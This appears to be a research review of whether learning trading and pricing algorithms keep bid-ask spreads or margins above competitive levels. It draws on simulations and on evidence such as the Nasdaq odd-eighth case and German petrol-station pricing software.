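- The punishment outweighed the gain in all 10,000 comparisons, but without noise the 500 repetitions for each pair are almost identical. The comparisons amount to ten pairs, tested in both directions.
- Deviations like the forced one became rarer after about 18,000 training sales, which could mean that punishment had begun to deter them. But the programs' random variation was also shrinking on a fixed schedule until sale 30,000, which would make such trades rarer anyway.
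- The punishing program could have earned more with a milder response. Koulouris and Campajola take this as a sign of strong punishment, but a slightly inaccurate strategy would look the same.
- They also check that the rival changed its timing enough to cause the loss. Any response that outweighs the gain passes this check automatically, because they derive the required change from that condition.

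### Punishment that high prices do not need

Programs can learn to punish even when punishment is not what keeps prices high, as a study of electricity markets shows. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four power generators that repeatedly bid to supply a small network. Each generator's program chose how steeply its asking price rose with output, using its own past bids, output and profits, and past prices across the network. The researchers trained the programs in 18 markets, for 100,000 rounds each, then closely examined three markets that looked suspicious. In all three, transmission limits restricted competition.

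One generator was first made to bid as profitably as it could against its rivals' latest bids. In two markets with low demand, rivals responded by lowering their bids, which reduced the deviating generator's profit, and later returned to their old bids. In one of those markets, only two of the three rivals responded this way. In the third market, which had medium demand, rivals did not clearly punish the deviating generator, and it kept its gain.

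Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. Punishment disappeared in both low-demand markets, but bids did not fall consistently. They had expected lower prices and profits if the behaviour was collusive. They still count the result as support for collusion because the punishment disappeared, but they acknowledge that transmission limits give some generators market power that doesn't depend on memory. The result is nearly the opposite of Dou and colleagues' finding that removing the previous price eliminated the extra profit. In the electricity markets, the threat of punishment seems to account for little of the high bids.

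The third test was a best-response check. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou started from the learned bids, calculated the most profitable bid for each generator in turn, and repeated the process. In the low-demand markets, the first generators to change their bids gained, but profits later fell below the level the programs had learned. This pattern fits collusion and incomplete learning equally well. Colliard and colleagues' dealers would show it too, because a single undercut is profitable but repeated undercutting would bring both dealers' profits close to zero. Because the check uses calculated replies, it doesn't show how the trained programs would react.

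The training method also makes the study less informative about independent firms, because the networks that estimated each generator's future profit could use joint market information during training. Cont and Xiong withheld such information from their dealers.

### Which market makers pass

None of the market-making simulations described so far has passed a deviation test. The table shows what each type of program can react to after it stops learning.

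| Simulation | What a trained program can react to | Deviation test |
|---|---|---|
| Colliard and colleagues, main experiment | Nothing | Cannot pass |
| Guarino and colleagues | Nothing | Cannot pass |
| Cont and Xiong | Its own inventory | Cannot pass |
| Han, programs without memory | Nothing | Cannot pass |
| Han, programs with memory | Previous quotes | Not tested |

According to Dou and colleagues, another market-making study, by Álvaro Cartea and colleagues, also uses programs that take no account of past events. Wang and colleagues measure coordination without forcing a program to undercut its rivals.

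The wide spreads in these memoryless simulations must therefore have a cause other than punishment. Possible causes are noisy profits, avoidance of losses and linked learning, which can operate together. For Cont and Xiong's dealers, the training market may also explain part of the gap. The evidence that learning programs punish comes from studies of sellers of ordinary goods, power generators, speculators and traders selling a holding.

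Market makers might still learn to punish if they had the right information, which a transparent order book would provide. Han's far-sighted programs with memory are the obvious programs to test, because they earned more than otherwise identical programs without memory. A researcher could stop their learning, force undercuts of several sizes and measure whether each undercut costs the undercutter more than it gains. Retraining the same programs without memory, and with different starting estimates, would show whether the spread depends on the threat of punishment.

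## Which market conditions widen or narrow the spread

Market conditions can affect spreads even when no program punishes undercutting. They can change the competitive spread, and they can change the programs' markup over it by making it easier or harder to learn that undercutting pays. The markup and the competitive spread can move in opposite directions. For example, having more varied clients narrows the competitive spread, but it widened the spreads that Colliard and colleagues' programs quoted.

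### The number of market makers

Colliard and colleagues ran their request-for-quote market with three to ten Q-learning programs. Quoted and realised spreads fell gradually towards the competitive level as the number of programs rose, although in theory a third market maker should make no difference if the best price wins every trade.

They attribute this to tied dealers splitting the profit. When ten dealers all ask 5.0, each expects to earn 0.06 per client, compared with 0.30 each when there are two. A dealer who undercuts the others by asking 4.9 expects 0.59 in either case, so undercutting gains more when there are more dealers. The table repeats the earlier calculation of how many tries it takes for the gain from undercutting by 0.1 to exceed two standard errors.

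| Dealers | Gain when all ask 5.0 | Tries needed | Gain when all ask 3.5 | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 85 | 0.11 | 456 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 47 | 0.16 | 225 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 32 | 0.20 | 147 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 25 | 0.23 | 112 |

With ten dealers, learning to undercut an ask of 3.5 takes only slightly more tries than learning to undercut an ask of 5.0 with two dealers, so prices should fall further before learning stalls. With more dealers, it is also more likely that at least one has a good estimate of what a lower price would earn. A single undercut takes every sale from the others, which then have to try something else. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the larger gain from undercutting.

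Cont and Xiong also found that quotes narrowed with more dealers, but most of the narrowing came from adding a third. They ran their simulation 100 times each with three, five and ten dealers. Quotes were narrower than with two dealers at every inventory level, but they were not clearly narrower with five or ten dealers than with three.

Cont and Xiong suspect that the larger groups needed more training. Groups of ten dealers shared 250,000 requests, the same number as groups of two, so each dealer made roughly 25,000 trades instead of 125,000. With ten dealers, average rewards were negative for most of the training. These runs are therefore weak evidence of what ten well-trained dealers would do.

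### Tick size

A smaller tick makes undercutting more profitable, because a market maker gives up less on each sale to take its rival's business. But it also gives a program more prices to test. Colliard and colleagues compared five tick sizes while keeping the range of prices and the exploration schedule almost unchanged. The next table, calculated from their settings, shows both effects for a one-tick undercut when two dealers ask 5.0.

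| Tick | Prices to test | Random tries per price | Gain from undercutting | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 13 | 962 | 0.12 | 420 |
| 0.50 | 27 | 463 | 0.23 | 129 |
| 0.10 | 139 | 90 | 0.29 | 85 |
| 0.05 | 279 | 45 | 0.30 | 82 |
| 0.01 | 1,399 | 9 | 0.30 | 80 |

Spreads widened as the tick size fell from 1.00 to 0.10, then narrowed slightly as it fell further. In the Glosten-Milgrom equilibrium, a smaller tick size narrows spreads over the whole range.

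Colliard and colleagues attribute the widening to the smaller number of tries per price. This explanation fits the results for coarse ticks, but at a tick of 0.01 spreads did not widen further, even though a program gets only nine random tries per price. This is possibly because the programs' high starting estimates make them try every price many times anyway. At their learning rate, an estimate takes about 270 tries without a sale to fall from 4.5 to 0.30. A finer grid also offers more ways to undercut. A program asking 5.0 has more than 140 lower asks that would earn it more at a tick of 0.01, versus fourteen at a tick of 0.10.

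In a second experiment, Colliard and colleagues adjusted exploration so that the programs tried each price at random about 90 times at every tick size. Smaller ticks then narrowed spreads. This supports their explanation, but the adjustment also changed how long exploration lasted. At a tick of 0.01, each program made about 126,000 random quotes instead of 12,500, and the chance of a random quote fell to 2% after about 490,000 clients instead of 49,000. Slower declines in exploration had already lowered asks at an unchanged tick size, so the smaller tick may not explain all of the narrowing.

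According to HEC Paris, cutting tick sizes can therefore backfire. The risk is greatest if firms don't adjust their programs' exploration when the tick changes. However, only cuts from coarse ticks widened spreads in the experiment. Cuts below a tick of 0.10, which is about a thirtieth of the programs' average half-spread, narrowed spreads slightly.

In *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, Cartea, Chang and Penalva studied the same question by replacing each update of a program's estimates or choices with its average, rather than simulating every random order. When the learning rate is small, these average steps form a nearly continuous path, which differential equations can describe. Cartea and colleagues traced these paths from thousands of random starting points and recorded where they ended.

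Their market has two market makers, no adverse selection and half-spreads of up to 2. The narrower quote is more likely to win an order but doesn't always win. If a market maker quotes a half-spread *a* and its rival quotes *b*, its chance of winning is

e^(−μa) / (e^(−μa) + e^(−μb)),

where a higher μ makes it more certain that the narrower quote wins.

A large tick can produce several equilibria that are far apart. Suppose μ is about 2.5. If the market makers could choose any half-spread, both would quote about 0.80 in equilibrium. With a tick of 1, they could both quote 1 or both quote 2, and in either case neither would gain by changing its quote alone. With a tick of 0.1, the only equilibria with matching quotes are at 0.8 and 0.9. Cartea and colleagues prove that the range of equilibria converges to a single quote as the tick shrinks.

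They also prove that four of the five learning rules they study lead to one of these equilibria under suitable conditions. A smaller tick therefore limits how far those rules can widen spreads. In simulations of two of these four rules, the profit index fell from 0.2–0.3 to about zero. The fifth rule, ordinary Q-learning, rarely reached an equilibrium, and its index fell only from 0.3–0.4 to 0.2–0.3.

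The finer grid also slowed learning. At one quote per millisecond, the learning rules that reach equilibrium would take about 33 minutes to do so with a tick of 1 and 8.5 trading days with a tick of 0.1. Spreads could stay wide until then.

Both studies find that programs take longer to learn when a smaller tick gives them more prices to choose from. In Cartea and colleagues' model the delay is temporary because the programs keep learning until they settle, whereas Colliard and colleagues' programs may stop exploring before then. Cartea and colleagues' equations also average out the luck in profits, and that luck is one of the main obstacles to undercutting in Colliard and colleagues' market. A smaller tick is most likely to narrow the spread when programs can keep learning and their profits aren't too noisy.

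### Whether the best price wins

A wide spread can also reflect how a market allocates orders. Suppose the two market makers in the last example both quote 0.9, with a tick of 0.1. Each earns 0.45 per order. If the best price always won, cutting to 0.8 would earn 0.80. But when μ is about 2.5, the narrower quote wins only 56% of orders and earns slightly less than 0.45, so neither market maker gains by undercutting. Cartea and colleagues suggest that random delays are one reason the best price might not win, because a better quote can reach the exchange too late.

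With *N* market makers and no tick, the competitive half-spread in their model is

N / ((N − 1) × μ),

up to the maximum of 2. Doubling μ halves it. It also falls by a quarter when the number of market makers rises from two to three, and by about another quarter between three and ten. A gradual fall with entry is therefore evidence of imperfect learning only in markets where the best price wins outright, like Colliard and colleagues'. In Cont and Xiong's market it doesn't, so ordinary competition probably explains part of the fall there.

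Making the best price more certain to win did not make Q-learning competitive. Cartea and colleagues' Q-learning programs tended to quote above the widest equilibrium, especially when μ was high. Many pairs also ended with unequal quotes. With a tick of 1 and μ at 2, one program could remain stuck at a half-spread of 2 while its rival quoted 1. It then earned 0.24 per order while its rival earned 0.88, although it could have earned 0.50 by matching its rival's quote.

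### A better-informed rival

A market maker that predicts prices better than its competitors can avoid trades that are about to lose money. This may leave more of those trades for the competitors, which gives them a reason to widen their spreads. But if the better predictor also narrows its own spread, they lose more business by widening theirs. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested which effect is stronger.

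In the simulated order book, a hidden state determines whether there are more buyers or more sellers, which tends to push the price up or down. The state has an 80% chance of persisting from one step to the next. One market maker receives a signal about it, and the researchers varied how often the signal was right. The other market makers receive no signal but can see everyone's quotes. A background quote, which represents the rest of the market, competes for the same orders, and quotes closer to the market price are more likely to win them.

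Each market maker trained its own actor and critic networks for 10 million steps without sharing information. Oberle and colleagues ran the training ten times for most settings and tested each run on 1,000 trading sessions. The table shows the results with one informed and two uninformed market makers. Each spread is the ask minus the bid, and the payoffs include a penalty for holding inventory.

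| How often the signal is right | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed market maker's spread | 2.56 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.29 |
| Uninformed market makers' spread | 2.62 | 2.62 | 2.61 | 2.59 |
| Informed market maker's payoff | 46.9 | 51.6 | 66.0 | 94.5 |
| Uninformed market makers' payoff | 45.3 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 39.3 |

The uninformed market maker's spread barely moved. Oberle and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a change larger than a margin chosen in advance. An ordinary significance test cannot establish that nothing changed, because it can miss a change when there is too little data. The data ruled out a change larger than their margin of about 0.1, or roughly 4% of the spread. The informed market maker's spread fell by 0.27 and failed the same test, so the method could detect a real response.

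When the comparison was repeated with different numbers of market makers, order sizes, background quotes and execution rules, the uninformed spread never widened significantly. It passed the equivalence test in most settings, including one where the best price always traded first. With two market makers, the estimate came from only five runs and was too imprecise to pass. The uninformed spread narrowed significantly in one setting, by 0.11, when the background quote had a quarter of its usual weight. The market makers then had more business to compete for, and the uninformed ones followed their rival's narrower quotes.

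Part of the explanation is that the background quote absorbed most of the losing trades that the informed market maker avoided. Oberle and colleagues checked this by making the background quote widen after losses. As the informed market maker's signal improved, more losing trades then reached its uninformed rivals, but they still did not widen their spreads. The researchers conclude that the informed market maker's narrower quotes made widening too costly.

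The uninformed market makers could protect their profits better by inferring the likely price move from the rival's quotes and shifting their own bid and ask in the same direction than by widening their spread. When the signal was always right, a simple fixed quote earned 24.2 less per session than the learned strategy. Widening the quote when a price move seemed likely reduced this shortfall to 18.2, while shifting the quote in the rival's direction reduced it to 4.5.

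These findings cover only one kind of information advantage. The informed market maker never trades against its rivals' quotes, and its signal doesn't change how many losing trades the market contains. A larger share of informed customers would still widen the competitive spread, as in the Glosten-Milgrom model. The learned strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, and some market makers learned poorly when the signal was weak. Oberle and colleagues also don't compare spreads with a competitive benchmark, so the uninformed spread could be steady but still above the competitive level.

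The background quote, which represents the rest of the market, affected the spread much more than the rival's information did. Reducing the quote's weight from twice its usual level to a quarter of it widened the uninformed spread from 2.51 to 2.90 and more than tripled the uninformed payoff. The number of market makers mattered little by comparison, perhaps because the background quote already supplied much of the competition. The uninformed spread was about 2.6 with two or three market makers and 2.57 with four.

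### What each program can see

Oberle and colleagues also trained market makers that could not see each other's quotes, in a market where the background quote partly adjusted to losses. These market makers set wider spreads than those that could see rivals' quotes, by 0.12 in one comparison and 0.30 in another. Visible quotes therefore seem to have increased competition in that market.

A firm may still prefer to ignore its rivals' quotes. In the main setting, Oberle and colleagues replaced an uninformed market maker with one that had first trained without seeing rivals' quotes. After some further training, it earned 12 to 25 more per session than the one it replaced, mostly because it held less inventory. But its rivals had stopped learning, and the advantage might disappear if they could adapt.

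Programs that see only their own profits can also learn to compete, depending on how they learn from those profits. Two of the rules that reached equilibrium in Cartea and colleagues' analysis, EXP3 and frequency-adjusted Q-learning, give more weight to results from rarely used quotes, which helps correct estimates that ordinary Q-learning leaves out of date. Seeing the winning quote can help further, as it did with Guarino and colleagues' counterfactual updating. But visible quotes also make it possible to punish a rival for undercutting, so more information doesn't always narrow spreads.

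### Different algorithms and unequal speeds

Most of these simulations pair identical programs, although competing firms may well use different ones. Cartea and colleagues cite their related work on over-the-counter markets, where dealers trade directly with clients. Some programs in that work favour prices whose profits are still uncertain enough that they might turn out to be the best. Pairing one of these programs with an EXP3 program led to lower excess profits than using only programs of the first kind.

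Mixing learning rules can also leave one program at a disadvantage. In Cartea and colleagues' analysis, each of the other rules could lead Q-learning to settle on a quote that was not its best response. Spreads can still be wide in such a market, because a rival may profit from keeping the disadvantaged program's quotes wide, as Colliard and colleagues' well-informed dealer did.

Colliard and colleagues also let one dealer change its program's learning rate or exploration speed while its rival kept the baseline settings. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth cut the dealer's profit from 0.28 to 0.10 per client. Changing the exploration speed made no statistically clear difference, even after 1,000 runs. More exploration helped the dealer undercut at first, but its rival eventually lowered its prices in response, and both earned less.

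In their slides, Colliard and colleagues conclude that slower algorithms are, if anything, more profitable because they commit a dealer to high prices. But the slow learning rate produced much lower profit, which is evidence against this claim as a general rule. They also tested all 81 combinations of the two dealers' settings, and in five of them neither dealer had a clear reason to change its settings. In one of those five, both algorithms reduced exploration at the slowest rate, which had lowered asks. A dealer acting in its own interest therefore won't necessarily choose the settings that produce the widest spreads.

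Learning speed is different from trading speed. Cartea and colleagues suggest modelling a faster trader as one that wins a larger share of orders at the same price, but they don't simulate this. Their results therefore cannot show whether one fast firm would narrow spreads or discourage slower firms from competing.

### Sudden changes in volatility

Colliard and colleagues' programs widened the spread when volatility suddenly rose but didn't narrow it when volatility suddenly fell. After a million clients, the researchers changed the gap between the asset's two possible values for the next 1,000 clients. When the gap grew from 4 to 7, the average half-spread rose from about 3 to almost 4 within a few hundred clients, then gradually fell after the gap returned to 4. When the gap shrank from 4 to 1, the spread didn't change.

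Suppose both programs ask 5.0 and the asset's average value remains 2. The larger gap cuts each program's expected profit from 0.30 to 0.09 per client, so its estimate for 5.0 soon falls below its estimate for another ask. The smaller gap raises expected profit to 0.40, which raises the estimate for 5.0. Each program would earn more by undercutting the other, but it has stopped testing lower prices.

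Competitive spreads would also widen when volatility rises, so this widening is not a sign of poor learning. The algorithms' failure to narrow spreads when volatility falls is harder to reconcile with competition.

| Condition | Effect on spreads | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More market makers | Usually narrower | Fairly strong on direction, but part of the fall can be ordinary competition |
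| Smaller tick, same exploration | Wider when cut from a coarse tick, slightly narrower when cut from a fine one | Moderate, from one simulated market |
| Smaller tick, with enough exploration or continued learning | Narrower | Fairly strong, from two different methods, but the gains are limited for ordinary Q-learning |
| Best price more certain to win | Narrower competitive spread, unclear effect on the markup | Strong for the competitive spread in the model, weak for the markup |
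| More competition from the rest of the market | Narrower | Moderate, with a large effect in one model |
| Better-informed rival | No significant widening by the uninformed, and sometimes narrowing | Strong within one model |
| Rivals' quotes visible | Narrower in one direct comparison, but could support punishment | Mixed |
| Different algorithms | Depends on the pairing | Weak |
| Sudden rise in volatility | Wider | Moderate, from one simulated market |
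| Sudden fall in volatility | No change | Moderate, from one simulated market |

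## What evidence from real markets shows

Nobody knows the exact competitive spread in a real market, so researchers look for events that change how sellers compete and measure how spreads or profit margins change afterwards. The best-documented case of market makers keeping spreads wide involved people, not algorithms.

### The Nasdaq dealers

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers could quote most stocks in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found almost no odd eighths, such as 20⅛ or 20⅜, in the quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks. If every dealer quotes only in quarters, the best bid and the best ask are at least 25 cents apart. Differences in trading activity and other influences on spreads did not explain the pattern.

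Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple on the next trading day. Individual dealers' quotes for Apple and Microsoft showed that virtually all the dealers had switched together.

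Two years later, the US government brought an antitrust case against 24 firms. The evidence in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) included more than 225 depositions and about 4,500 hours of recorded phone calls between traders. Traders described a convention, at least three decades old, that a dealer whose bid and ask were 75 cents or more apart quoted only in quarters. To use odd eighths, the dealer first had to narrow its spread below 75 cents, which exposed it to more unwanted trades.

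Dealers who broke the convention got phone calls telling them to stop, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them. Every quote appeared on every dealer's screen, so a dealer could not undercut in secret. In one recorded call, two trading assistants said they would sometimes like to offer a stock at an odd eighth, but one remarked that "you'd give that wish up in a second to keep the spread".

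The Department of Justice found no evidence that the dealers had met and expressly agreed on the convention, but it argued that a custom had become an agreement. Phone calls helped to enforce the convention, so the collusion was not purely tacit. The convention survived with ten to twelve market makers in the average large Nasdaq stock, far more than the two or three in most of the simulations.

Spreads continued to fall after the first few days. In a sample of 224 heavily traded stocks, the average gap between the best bid and ask fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996. A customer who bought and later sold 1,000 shares at the quoted prices would have saved $120.

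The US securities regulator, the SEC, censured the dealers' association that oversaw Nasdaq in August 1996. The SEC found that the association had known of evidence of the convention by 1990 and failed to investigate properly. The association neither admitted nor denied the findings. The 24 firms also admitted nothing, but they agreed to stop harassing dealers who narrowed spreads and to record and check a sample of their traders' calls.

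Investors separately sued 37 firms, which denied wrongdoing, according to CBS News. The settlement was $1.027 billion, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Settlement Checks Are In the Mail* (2000) reported about 1.25 million claimants, which works out to an average of roughly $820 each before any costs.

### Could the wide spreads have been innocent?

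The main explanation that doesn't involve collusion is "preference trading", in which a broker sends its customers' orders to a chosen dealer, who fills them at the best price in the market even if another dealer is quoting it. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that this practice and the economic characteristics of each stock could account for the missing odd eighths.

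This gives dealers less reason to undercut each other. Suppose a dealer's regular customers buy 10,000 shares and sell 10,000 shares a day. With a spread of 25 cents, the dealer earns $2,500 a day before costs. If it narrows the market's spread to 12.5 cents, it earns only $1,250 from the same customers and has to double its order volume to make up the difference. But the other dealers can keep their customers by filling orders at the new price, so few orders are likely to move.

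On Instinet, a private trading system for brokers and large investors, the same dealers used odd and even eighths about equally for the same stocks, and about 85% of their quotes were better than Nasdaq's best price. The SEC took this as evidence that the convention was artificial. However, Instinet prices did not affect the price at which dealers filled public orders, so preference trading would also lead dealers to quote better prices on Instinet than on Nasdaq.

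*Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) studied stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the New York or American stock exchange. Spreads fell sharply and immediately after the move, but only for stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths. This is evidence against a cost-based explanation, because spreads that reflected the cost of trading those particular stocks should have stayed wide. It is weaker evidence against preference trading, because changing exchange also changes how orders reach market makers.

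Barclay consulted for the investors in the lawsuit, and the dealers' lawyers hired an economist from the consulting firm Cornerstone Research. The firm's *In re NASDAQ Market-Makers Antitrust Litigation* reports the conclusion that collusion was "extraordinarily unlikely" to explain the pattern.

Preference trading explains the phone calls less well. If dealers had nothing to gain by undercutting, others would have had little reason to pressure them not to do it. Some traders also testified that they would have quoted odd eighths if not for the convention.

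The speed of the change is also hard to explain by trading costs, which rarely change that fast. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, examined 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The switch often took no more than a day and came with a dramatic change in spreads. Fear of lawsuits could have led dealers to narrow spreads after May 1994 even if the wide ones had been innocent. But spreads were still narrower almost two years later, so dealers could evidently stay in business at those prices.

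The most plausible reading is that preference trading made undercutting less rewarding, and that pressure from other dealers deterred those who still wanted to undercut. A later reform addressed a different problem, the separation between public and private prices. According to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), rules phased in from January 1997 brought the prices that market makers posted on private electronic networks into Nasdaq's displayed best quotes.

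The Nasdaq episode also suggests how to tell coordination from incomplete learning in real data. The dealers changed their quotes together when newspapers exposed them, although their trading profits had given them no new reason to. Colliard and colleagues' programs would have kept quoting as before, because they respond only to their own profits. Their owners could reprogram them, but each firm's quotes might then change on a different day.

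### High-frequency traders in Canada

More recent evidence comes from markets where programs set the quotes. *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard and Garriott, 2019) studied Alpha, a new Canadian stock exchange where 11 high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast automated programs, began trading over four years. As more of them arrived, spreads on Alpha converged to those on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Other traders' effective spreads, which measure what customers pay relative to the midpoint of the best quotes, also improved, as did realised spreads.

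*High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard, Garriott and Pomeranets), an earlier version of the study, found that existing firms narrowed their spreads after a competitor that mainly posted quotes entered the market. Revenue data suggested that new competitors also made high-frequency trading less profitable. The existing firms had therefore probably been earning more on each trade than it cost them, although some of the excess may have covered fixed costs such as technology.

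Colliard and colleagues note that this gradual fall resembles the one in their simulations and that the standard model cannot explain it. But learning isn't the only alternative. Brogaard and Garriott suggest that the firms competed through the quantity they offered to trade rather than through price alone. In the textbook version of quantity competition, with identical firms and demand that falls in a straight line, the markup is

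(highest price anyone would pay − cost) / (N + 1),

where *N* is the number of firms. The markup is a third of that gap with two firms, a sixth with five and a twelfth with eleven. It falls gradually even though every firm knows exactly what it is doing. A gradual fall is also normal when the best price doesn't always win the order.

Learning is an unlikely cause, because the earlier version of the study dates from 2014 and Colliard and colleagues write in 2025 that trading algorithms followed fixed rules "until recently". Cause and effect could also run the other way, with high-frequency firms joining Alpha because its trading was growing. Growth alone can narrow spreads.

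A change in Canadian regulatory fees in April 2012 offers a cleaner test of the overall effect of automated quoting. The change affected firms that sent and cancelled large numbers of quotes. In *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) found that the number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30% and spreads across the market rose by 9%. Automated quoting therefore seems to have made trading cheaper. Spreads could still include a markup, because they can be narrower than they would be without automated quoting but wider than they would be under full competition.

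### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The strongest field evidence that pricing algorithms weaken competition comes from markets for ordinary goods. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour that are typical of software. They found that most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available.

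A simple comparison of margins before and after adoption could mislead. For example, a station might buy the software because it already expects local competition to weaken, in which case its margin would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made at a brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A brand-wide decision makes each of the brand's stations more likely to adopt but is less likely to depend on conditions in any one town.

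The results varied with local competition:

- Stations without a local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting, according to the Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, version of the study.
- In areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted.
- When both adopted, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version by Assad and colleagues.

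The pattern points to a change in how stations compete, because stations without a competitor should also have gained if the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

Speed is another possible explanation. If a station can match a price cut within minutes, its rival has little to gain from cutting, even if both follow simple rules. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews related evidence, including a study by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showing that prices rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing technology. The petrol stations don't quite fit this explanation, because margins stayed the same when only one station adopted algorithmic pricing.

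The study also doesn't show that trial-and-error learning raised the margins. The software is proprietary, so researchers cannot inspect it. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) describes the petrol algorithms as neural networks that rely on existing data sets rather than learning by interacting with the market, as Q-learning does.

The 28% increase cannot be applied to dealers' spreads. A petrol station has a few neighbours, sees their prices and knows what it paid for its fuel. A dealer faces adverse selection and may never see the quotes that beat its own, and not seeing them makes it harder to learn to punish undercutting. Han points out that dealers also bear inventory risk and change their prices far more often. Because its quotes are visible, an order book is more like the petrol market than a request-for-quote market is.

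### Whether algorithms collude more than people

Dealers have kept spreads wide without algorithms, so high prices in a simulation don't show that algorithms make markets less competitive than they already are. Werner compared people with Q-learning programs by having both play the same game.

Two or three firms sell an identical product that costs them nothing to produce. In each round they choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers buy at the lowest price if it is 4 or less. Werner uses a price of 1 as the competitive benchmark, and a cartel would charge 4. After each round there is a 95% chance of another. Participants saw everyone's past prices but could not communicate, and each played three games against different people. The programs took the previous round's prices as input and had trained against each other beforehand.

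| Average market price | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| People only, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People only, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| People only, all games | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One program, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two programs and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Programs only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

With two firms, the programs were clearly better at colluding than people and came close to the cartel price. With three firms, they charged more than inexperienced people did, but the difference had disappeared by the third game. That comparison used only seven independent groups of participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

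The program that Werner chose to play against people charged 4 if every firm had charged 4, or every firm had charged 1, in the previous round, and charged 1 otherwise. Suppose two such programs are each charging 4 and earning 120 per round. If one undercuts to 3, it earns 180 that round, but both then charge 1 and earn 30 each in the next round before returning to 4. The undercutter earns 210 over the two rounds instead of 240.

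The same punishment would be too weak with three firms. Each earns 80 per period at a price of 4, so an undercutter would earn 180 and then 20, a total of 200 over the two periods instead of 160. This helps explain why an extra firm lowered prices so much more among programs than among people. Some groups of three programs learned longer punishments, though, and undercutting was unprofitable in 63% of three-firm simulations, compared with 81% of two-firm ones.

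Markets that mixed people and programs gave less cause for concern. One program facing one person produced about the same prices as two people. Prices were lower with two people and one program than with three people, although the evidence for a difference was weak (*p* = 0.07). Prices may therefore not rise if only some firms in a market adopt learning programs. Similarly, the petrol stations had higher margins only where both stations had adopted programs.

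The experiment probably understates how well people can collude outside the laboratory. Nasdaq's dealers had known each other for years and could phone anyone who broke the convention, whereas Werner's participants were strangers who could not speak to each other. The programs also had an easier task than market makers do, because they saw every price and the same prices always earned the same profit. The result is good evidence that two programs can collude tacitly better than two people in a transparent market without noise. It has little bearing on Colliard and colleagues' dealers, which cannot punish a rival.

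### The missing evidence on learning market makers

None of these studies identifies tacit collusion by learning algorithms that make markets. The Nasdaq dealers were people, the Canadian firms probably used fixed rules, and the German software set petrol prices.

It is also unclear how many firms use quoting programs that learn while trading. Colliard and colleagues cite figures for algorithmic trading's share of stock and currency trading, but these don't answer the question because they come from studies published in 2014 and 2019 and cover any kind of algorithm. They also give a figure of 21% for the share of US Treasury trading by firms that trade their own money and rely on algorithms, but this includes programs with fixed rules.

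Evidence from online shops is slightly more specific. Werner cites a survey of pricing tools sold to online merchants, in which vendors described 27% of the tools as self-learning. A vendor's description is weak evidence of how a tool works, and market makers are more likely to build their own software.

Werner also argues that Q-learning is usually too slow to train in a live market, so firms would train a program in a simulated market and then deploy it with its strategy fixed. If market makers do this, their programs may not collude, because Calvano and colleagues' programs needed further learning to collude with new partners.

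A study that could settle the question would need several kinds of data:

- **Which programs learn.** Researchers need to know when each firm adopted a learning program, what information it uses and whether it keeps learning while it trades.
- **All quotes.** In request-for-quote markets, this includes losing responses and a record of what each dealer could see at the time.
- **Each firm's costs.** A realised half-spread above zero may simply cover handling costs or compensate for inventory risk.
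- **A reason for adoption that is unrelated to market conditions.** A software supplier's release date could play the part that headquarters decisions played in the petrol study.

Researchers could then compare assets for which no dealer, one dealer or every dealer uses a learning program. Records of exploration would be especially valuable, because when a program undercuts at random to learn, news and costs did not cause the cut. Each such cut is therefore a small test, in a live market, of how rivals respond to a deviation. Their responses would help to show whether wide spreads depend on punishment or on incomplete learning.

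Trading firms rarely publish which quotes came from a learning program or which of those were random, and this is probably a bigger obstacle to research than the number of trades. Suppose learning programs raised the average realised half-spread from 1.00 to 1.28 basis points, the same proportional rise as at the petrol stations, and the profit on a single trade had a standard deviation of 10 basis points. If trades were independent, about 10,000 before adoption and 10,000 afterwards would make the difference about two standard errors. A real study would need more because trades close together are related, but a heavily traded stock can produce 10,000 trades in a day.

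## How a regulator could detect it

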